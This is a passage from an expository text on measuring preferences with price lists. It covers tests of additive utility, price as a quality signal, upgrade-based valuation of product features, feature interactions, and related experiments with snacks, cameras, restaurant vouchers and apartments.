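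2. The better snack and $2 give V = 4 + 2 + 0.4 = 6.4. The lesser snack and $c give 2 + 1.1c, so c = 4.
3. The better snack alone should then be as good as $4. It is, so she passes.

Under V = q + m + 0.05q²m, b is again 2, but the better snack and $2 now give V = 4 + 2 + 1.6 = 7.6. The lesser snack and $c give V = 2 + 1.2c, which equals 7.6 when c is about 4.67. The better snack alone should then be as good as $4.67, but it is only as good as $4, so no choice of curves can fit these answers.

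Bouyssou and Pirlot also state the converse. An additive formula represents a person's preferences if they are complete and consistent, if preferences over one attribute do not change direction with the level of the other, and if the Thomsen condition holds everywhere. The theorem also needs some technical conditions: both attributes must matter, it must be possible to match outcomes exactly by adjusting either attribute, and enough small steps must eventually cover any distance. With three or more attributes that matter, the Thomsen condition need not be assumed separately, because the requirement about direction becomes stronger.

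For two attributes, a weaker condition can be used instead. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) uses the hexagon condition, which Wakker identified in 1989, and describes it as the weakest its authors know of. It covers only the case where the steps on both attributes are equal in size. To test it, an experimenter would have to find a snack of exactly the right quality. The Thomsen condition is more practical because it can be tested with any two snacks by adjusting only the money.

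### A test with two snacks

With no money at the start and "no snack" as the lowest quality, the test needs three price lists:

1. Offer the lesser snack against cash. The switch point is b.
2. Offer the better snack against cash. The switch point is d.
3. Offer the better snack and $b against the lesser snack and a changing sum of money. The switch point is c.

An additive formula requires c = d, so someone who values the two snacks at $2 and $4 should find the $4 snack with $2 in cash as good as the $2 snack with $4 in cash.

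The same prediction follows from Im's model, even when context changes how much weight people give to an attribute. Both options contain one attribute worth $2 and one worth $4, and Im applies the same functions to quality and money, so exchanging the two amounts makes no difference. A clear failure of the prediction is therefore evidence against the whole family of models behind Im's guarantees, not just against the assumption that people add up dollars.

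The third list depends on an answer to the first, which gives people a reason to overstate b. The experimenter can instead show everyone preset sums of $1, $2 and $3 next to the better snack, then use the answers to estimate c at each person's own b. The second and third lists should have the same range and order. Otherwise, a tendency to favor the middle or the first option could make c differ from d.

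#### Noise

Individual answers are usually too noisy for this test. Suppose each switch point has an independent error with a standard deviation of 50 cents. An error in b also carries over to c, so c − d has a standard deviation of about 90 cents even for someone who satisfies the condition. The 67-cent violation in the example could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 people reduces the standard deviation to about 9 cents, so an average violation of the same size would be obvious.

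However, an average across people can hide violations if money makes better snacks more attractive to some people and less attractive to others. Testing each person on twelve pairs of snacks would reduce the error in that person's average to around 26 cents, if the errors are independent.

Bouyssou and Pirlot see it as a general weakness of standard sequences that one imprecise answer affects many later ones. They add that judgments of exact indifference are less reliable than plain preferences. Price lists record plain preferences, and a version of the condition applies to them. Someone who takes the lesser snack over $1.90, and takes the better snack with $1.90 over the lesser snack with $4.25, should also take the better snack over $4.25. The woman with the third formula makes the first two choices but takes the $4.25 over the better snack.

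When there are many snacks and sums of money, software can check all the choices together. Each choice becomes an inequality between unknown utilities, and linear programming, a standard method, can test whether any set of utilities satisfies them all. If none does, the researcher can look for the set that contradicts the fewest choices. Some contradictions will come from carelessness, so it helps to repeat some questions and see how often people answer them differently.

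Software can find the change of scale that makes the data most nearly additive, but a good fit doesn't prove that there is no interaction (Birnbaum, 1982). If the software is allowed to give two different values the same rescaled value, it can report a perfect fit even when the order of the answers violates additivity in every repetition of the experiment. The researcher should therefore check the order of the original answers. Birnbaum also points out that rescaling the data before or after averaging should lead to the same conclusions if the average is a median. That isn't generally true of the mean, so it is worth reporting the median of c − d too.

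Passing the test shows only that these snacks and sums of money revealed no lasting interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels of each attribute where no additive formula fits. Preferences in it keep the same direction throughout and no two options tie, so the Thomsen condition has nothing to test. Ruling out such cases requires longer chains of comparisons, and no fixed length is enough for every set of options.

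### When the price says something about quality

A price can also change what people believe about a product. Suppose a woman has never tried a certain snack and would value it at $2 if she knew nothing about its price. She thinks that expensive snacks tend to be better, so at price p she expects it to be worth

q(p) = 2 + 0.5p

Suppose a buyer infers a snack's quality from its price. In the $3 row of a buying list, she expects the snack to be worth $3.50 to her and buys it, but in the $5 row she expects it to be worth $4.50 and refuses. She switches at $4, where the price equals the value she expects, even though the snack is worth only $2 to her when she can't infer its quality from the price.

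More generally, if she values the product at q₀ without price information and each dollar of price adds s dollars to the quality she expects, she switches at a price of q₀/(1 − s). For the snack with q₀ = $2, she would switch at $10 if s = 0.8. If s is 1 or more, she would buy at every price.

This is not an interaction between quality and money in her preferences. She may still add up dollars, but one of the amounts she adds changes from row to row. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors attribute apparent interactions to a poor choice of attributes, and that explanation applies here. "Price" stands for both the money she gives up and a clue about the snack, and a model should treat these separately.

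The product-or-money list mentions no price, which probably helps. But if she takes the cash sum as a hint about what the snack costs in shops, her expected quality is 2 + 0.5m and she again switches at $4. People might also infer a typical price from the whole list. The average amount on a list from $0.50 to $8.00 in equal steps is $4.25, so someone who treats that as the typical price would expect a snack worth about $4.13. If the list ran to $12.00, she would expect one worth about $5.13. Widening the range alone would then raise the value measured with either kind of list.

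#### Evidence from experiments

The price-list experiments offer only indirect evidence about these effects. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found a range effect, and Mazar and colleagues found higher values when high prices were more likely. Both results would be expected if people treat the amounts as information, but they would also make sense if people simply stayed close to the numbers they saw.

Im's snack data give some reason to doubt that the price in each row had a strong effect. If people had drawn conclusions from prices but not from cash sums, their buying values would have been higher than their product-or-money values, but they were lower. Loss aversion could have hidden such an effect in the averages, but the slopes also suggest that it was small. With s = 0.5, differences between snacks would have been twice as large on the buying list, so switch points would have risen by about 58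 cents per dollar of shop price instead of 29. The data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 33 cents, which corresponds to an s of about 0.13. This assumes that nothing else, such as loss aversion, was flattening the slope. The snacks were also ordinary ones that many students had probably eaten before, so an unfamiliar wine would be a much harder test.

The 29 cents alone do not show that people judge quality by price, because shops may charge more for snacks that are bigger or better liked. Im did not ask participants what they thought the snacks cost, and acknowledges that the answers could have shifted toward the market price equally on both lists.

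#### Random prices and clear instructions

A randomly drawn price contains no information about the product. Someone who understands this has no reason to think better of the snack in the $5 row than in the $3 row, and she will switch at $2. But the draw helps only if people know about it and believe it. The instructions should say that the computer draws from the same range of prices for every product and that the shop price doesn't affect the draw. The range should actually be the same, as it was for all 30 snacks in Im's experiment. If cheap snacks get a list up to $5 and expensive ones a list up to $20, people can infer quality from the range, which the random draw was supposed to prevent.

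Letting people taste the snack first also helps here, because they have less need to guess its quality from the price. Stating the shop price would give everyone the same information, but it creates another problem, because few people will pay $4 for something they can buy nearby for $2.50.

A researcher who gives two groups different ranges can also check for any remaining effect by asking both groups afterward how good they expect the product to be and what they think it costs in shops. If the group with the higher range gives higher answers, people have inferred something false about the product from the list.

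Whether to remove the effect depends on the purpose of the study. On a well-explained list with random prices, the woman in the example switches at $2, which correctly measures what the snack is worth to her without price information. In a shop, where she believes that price reflects quality, she would pay up to $4, so a firm that set its price from the list would charge her half that.

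## Valuing one attribute of a product at a time

To value one feature of a product, such as a car's fuel economy, a researcher can offer two versions that differ only in that feature and find out how much money makes up for the worse one. This takes one price list per feature. But the answer can be wrong when nobody actually buys anything, and it can change with the product's other features.

### The upgrading method

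In *Eliciting preference for complex products*, Park, Ding and Rao (2008) developed a method of this kind and tried it with digital cameras. Participants started with a camera and could upgrade it one attribute at a time. For each upgrade that interested them, they stated the most they would pay, under the payment rule of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. At the end, they received the upgraded camera.

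This method predicted people's preferences significantly better than a self-explicated questionnaire, in which people rate features directly. Park, Ding and Rao (2007), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Complex Products*, describe the test as a within-subjects experiment, so differences between groups cannot explain the result. But good predictions don't prove the dollar values are right. If people understated the value of every upgrade by a third, the researcher could still predict which of two equally priced cameras they would prefer.

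Im analyzes a version in which the person doesn't buy anything. Two cars are identical, except that one uses 8.1 liters of fuel per 100 km and the other uses 9.5. In each row of the list, a person chooses between the more efficient car and the less efficient one plus a bonus of $d. If she switches at $1,500, the researcher concludes that the better fuel economy is worth $1,500 to her.

The two versions can give different answers, because loss aversion can lower the price she is willing to pay. Offering a bonus avoids this, but only if she doesn't already think of the better car as hers. If she does, she is selling an upgrade and, like the mug sellers, will probably ask too much for it.

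### Why the upgrade list needs linearity

Suppose the better fuel economy is worth t dollars to her and the worse fuel economy s dollars. In Im's model, the cars' other attributes cancel out because they are the same in both options. At the switch point,

u(t)w(t, s) = u(s)w(s, t) + u₀(d)

and therefore

u₀(d) = u(t)w(t, s) − u(s)w(s, t)

Under the linearity condition, a difference counts the same wherever it occurs, so the right side equals u₀(t − s). Injectivity then gives d = t − s. Without linearity, the list can be wrong, because she compares the bonus with no bonus but compares good fuel economy with fuel economy that already has some value.

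Two snacks worth $9 and $4 to a person show how large the error can be. With square-root utility, the better snack counts for 3 and the lesser one for 2. A bonus of $1 makes up the difference, so the upgrade list gives $1 instead of $5. The alternative is to value each snack against cash on its own product-or-money list and subtract. Those lists give $9 and $4 under every model in this table:

| How the person chooses | Upgrade list | Two whole-product lists, subtracted |
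|---|---|---|
| Adds up dollars | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Square-root utility | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Squared utility | $8.06 | $5.00 |
| Pairwise normalization, σ = 10 | $2.78 | $5.00 |

The $1 is still correct as a narrower measure. Someone with square-root utility would accept the lesser snack and $1 in place of the better one, so a researcher who wants to predict such swaps should use the upgrade list.

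Linearity is unnecessary if the worse version lacks the feature altogether. For a car with or without a navigation system, s is zero and the equation becomes u₀(d) = u₀(t), which implies d = t as long as u₀ is injective. Fuel economy has no natural zero, but a person may still compare the improvement with nothing if she thinks of the less efficient car as the starting point and the other as offering "$1,500 of savings".

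### What the subtraction assumes

In the table, subtracting one whole-product value from another works because the person sees each snack's quality as one attribute. Im makes this assumption for whole products but treats fuel economy, safety, comfort and navigation as separate attributes when analyzing the upgrading method. If people also consider these features separately when comparing a whole product with cash, subtraction can fail in cases where the upgrade list works.

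Suppose a product has two features, worth $3 and $4 to someone who gives more weight to larger differences, as in Kőszegi and Szeidl's focusing model. In the version of range normalization with linear utility and γ = 1, a difference of $3 counts for 3 × 3 = 9 and a difference of $4 for 16, so the whole product counts for 25, the same as $5 in cash. A product with only the $4 feature is worth $4 in cash. Subtracting $4 from $5 gives $1 for the other feature, whereas an upgrade list gives the correct $3.

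Relative thinking causes the opposite error. With γ = −0.5, the person would want $13.93 in place of the whole product, and subtraction would value the $3 feature at $9.93.

Im notes that the comparisons behind the accuracy results are balanced trade-offs, in which each option is better on the same number of attributes. An upgrade list always has this balance because it compares one feature with one sum of money. The balance is lost when a car with four separate features is compared with a single sum of cash. It seems plausible that people form one overall impression of a snack from its picture, but less plausible that they do so for a car presented as a table of specifications.

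Subtraction also makes the result less precise. Suppose whole-car lists with $500 steps show that one car is worth between $20,000 and $20,500 to a person and the other between $18,500 and $19,000. The difference could be from $1,000 to $2,000. An upgrade list from $0 to $3,000 in $100 steps would narrow the difference to a $100 range with only 31 rows.

### When features change each other's value

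So far, each feature has had a fixed value. Now suppose a woman who simply adds up dollars is considering a camera with two optional features, a zoom lens and an image stabilizer. She finds the stabilizer more useful with the zoom, because distant shots blur easily:

| Camera | Worth to her |
|---|---|
| Basic | $100 |
| With zoom | $140 |
| With stabilizer | $120 |
| With both | $180 |

Starting from the basic camera, the zoom is worth $40 and the stabilizer $20. These values add up to $60, but both features together are worth $80. If she upgrades one feature at a time, the values add up to $80, but each feature's value depends on the order. Each adds $40 if the zoom comes first, but if the stabilizer comes first, it adds $20 and the zoom adds $60.

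Averaging over the two orders gives $50 for the zoom and $30 for the stabilizer. This is one way to divide the $80, but a firm cannot learn from either average what she would pay to add that feature to a particular camera.

Features that do the same job have the opposite effect. If a longer-lasting battery is worth $30 to her, a spare battery $25 and both together $40, adding the separate values overstates their combined worth by $15. Each battery adds less value when she already has the other.

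As with quality and money, a change of scale can remove some interactions between features. Suppose a balcony adds 10% to the value of a $1 million apartment and parking adds 20%. The features are worth $100,000 and $200,000 separately and $320,000 together. The interaction disappears on a log scale, but a firm setting prices in dollars still has to allow for the extra $20,000.

#### Bidding for one upgrade with the next in mind

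Interactions can also distort bids if the experimenter carries out each upgrade before offering the next. Suppose the woman knows that she can bid for the stabilizer after bidding for the zoom, and that the computer draws each price uniformly between $0 and $100. If she has the zoom, the stabilizer is worth $40 to her, and the chance to buy it at a random price is worth 40²/200 = $8 on average. Without the zoom, the stabilizer is worth $20 and that chance is worth only 20²/200 = $2. Getting the zoom therefore raises the value of the chance by $6, so her best bid for the zoom is $46, even though the zoom adds only $40 to the basic camera's value.

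Using a fixed set of questions and drawing one row from all the lists for payment avoids this problem. One question might be about adding the zoom to the basic camera, and another about adding it to a camera with the stabilizer.

#### What separability lets a researcher define

Even ranking one aspect of an outcome by itself requires assuming that the ranking doesn't depend on the other aspects. Agranov and colleagues make this assumption, called separability, so that they can describe a person's preference between, say, a 10% and a 30% chance of a prize for someone else without specifying the prize. Otherwise, the person might prefer one chance when the prize is small and the other when it is large.

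The camera example satisfies a similar condition, since the zoom is an improvement with or without the stabilizer. We can therefore say that she prefers having a zoom, but we can put a single dollar value on it only if that value stays the same when the other features change.

### Restaurant vouchers

*Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?* (Bateman, Munro and colleagues, 1997) is the best-known incentivized test of whether the values of parts add up to the value of the whole. It used an incentive-compatible procedure to elicit values for vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal and for the whole meal. The values of the parts consistently added up to more than the value of the whole.

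Coyle (1996) describes the design in *Economic View*, a newspaper column. Volunteers received cash, or cash and vouchers for a main course, a dessert or both at a local pizza restaurant. They then said how much they would pay for vouchers or accept for the ones they had. To see what the result means for subtraction, suppose someone would pay £6 for the main course, £3 for the dessert and £8 for both. Subtracting £6 from £8 values the dessert at £2, a third less than the £3 they would state if asked about it directly.

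Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas (2006) explain in *Investigating the Characteristics of Stated Preferences* that two goods can be worth less together than the sum of their separate values if one partly replaces the other, without any inconsistency in people's preferences. For example, people who have just eaten a pizza have less appetite for dessert. Ordinary substitution like this is hard to tell apart from part-whole bias.

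A researcher can distinguish these explanations by giving some people the main-course voucher and asking what they would pay to add the dessert. If appetite is the whole explanation, these people should offer about £2, apart from any effect of having different amounts of cash. An answer of £3 would mean something else had lowered the value of the full meal.

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who ran the experiment, favored a different explanation. According to Coyle, he thought people's preferences depended on the cash and vouchers they started with, and were consistent once this was taken into account. Focusing could also contribute, if people treat the two courses as separate attributes. In the earlier example, features worth $3 and $4 were worth only $5 together, although neither changed the other's value. Relative thinking predicts the opposite, so the voucher result is some evidence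 against relative thinking as the main influence here.

The order of the questions also affects the answers, but this isn't always a sign of error. Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas distinguish two kinds of list. In an inclusive list, each good is added to the earlier ones, so its value can reasonably depend on its position. In an exclusive list, people value each good from the same starting point, so the order should make no difference. A researcher who adds upgrades one after another should therefore expect order effects, while one who starts every question from the basic camera should treat them as a possible sign of error.

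People's valuations may also depend on whether they know that more upgrades will follow. Bateman and colleagues cite an earlier study of improvements to a lake in Norfolk, England. People gave higher values, both at first and later on, when they started with the least valuable improvement and did not know that others would follow. Those answers were hypothetical, but it is easy to show everyone the full set of upgrades before the first question.

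### Asking about a concrete apartment

How a researcher describes the rest of the product can change the answers a great deal. Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Fair Allocation of Improvements*, needed to know how much homeowners valued features such as balconies and parking. They studied projects in Israel that replace an old building with a new one and give each owner a new apartment. A fair division depends partly on how much the owners valued their old apartments, which they have a reason to exaggerate.

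Asking owners about features makes exaggeration riskier for them. An owner who overstates the value of her old balcony may end up with a new apartment that has a balcony but suits her less well. Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove that, under their payment rule, no profitable exaggeration is free of risk while the features of the new apartments are unknown.

Respondents in pilot surveys valued each feature in isolation, for example by stating how much a balcony adds to the value of an apartment. Their answers often exceeded 90%. The model multiplies these effects, so two features valued at 90% each would make an apartment worth 3.6 times its base price, and five would make it worth almost 25 times its base price.

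Klein Elmalem and colleagues then changed the questions. In a typical new question, they told the person that an apartment without a balcony was worth 1 million and asked how much the person would pay for the same apartment with a balcony. They report that the answers became substantially more realistic and stable. This supports describing a concrete product, but the new question also asked for a price instead of a percentage, and that change alone may have improved the answers.

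Even with the new wording, some of the 45 apartment owners gave more than ten features effects of nearly 100%, which put the implied values of some apartments above 10 million shekels. The researchers kept these owners in the sample but shrank their answers so that an apartment's features together could at most double its base price. If someone had added 90% for each of ten features in the same apartment, this adjustment would reduce each effect to about 7%. The features would keep their ranking, but the size of their effects would come mostly from the researchers' limit.

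The survey was also hypothetical. People were asked about each feature only once, so the results cannot show whether its percentage effect is the same in other apartments. The researchers checked whether people valued a feature differently when their own home had it. Of 19 features, only a high floor and a view showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and the two differences had opposite signs. About one significant result would be expected by chance, so this is little evidence of an ownership effect, though 45 people are too few to rule one out.

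### How many questions each approach takes

An experimenter who suspects interactions can value whole products only, measure each feature at several baselines, or fit a model with interaction terms. The table shows the minimum number of price lists when each feature is either present or absent:

| Features | Each feature at one baseline | Each feature at two baselines | Model with all pairs | Every whole product |
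|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 56 | 1,024 |

Valuing every whole product requires no assumption about how the features interact, but the number of lists doubles with each new feature. The experimenter must also have every version available to hand over. These problems are much smaller for a firm choosing between three possible cameras, since it needs only three lists and may not need to value individual features.

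Valuing each feature at two baselines is a way to look for interactions without using many price lists. The natural baselines are the bare product and the product with all the other features. If the zoom is worth $40 on the bare camera and $60 on the full one, its value depends on the other features. But equal values don't rule out interactions, because one feature might make the zoom more useful and another might make it less useful, so that the effects cancel out. Covering every possible baseline for five features would take 80 lists, more than it would take to value all 32 possible products.

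A model with interaction terms falls between these approaches. For features that are present (fᵢ = 1) or absent (fᵢ = 0), the worth of a product is

V = a + Σ bᵢfᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

where a is the worth of the bare product, bᵢ is what feature i adds to it, and cᵢⱼ is the extra worth of having features i and j together. For the camera, a is $100, the two b's are $40 and $20, and c is $20. The model assumes that three or more features have no further joint effect. With two features, it saves no questions, but with ten it needs 56 whole-product lists instead of 1,024.

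A real study needs more than the minimum, which leaves no answers for checking the model. If each switch point has an independent error with a standard deviation of $10, an estimate of c from four whole cameras has a standard deviation of $20, as large as the interaction. Comparing two upgrade lists, one with the stabilizer and one without, reduces the standard deviation to about $14. If the estimates were averaged over 100 people, either design would detect the interaction easily.

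Im's participants typed 60 switch points in sessions that lasted 15 minutes on average, so 56 lists may be feasible for simple products. Lists for unfamiliar cameras would take longer, and people might stop reading the descriptions. Splitting the lists between participants shortens the task, but the researcher then has to use the model to estimate each person's missing answers or report only average values.
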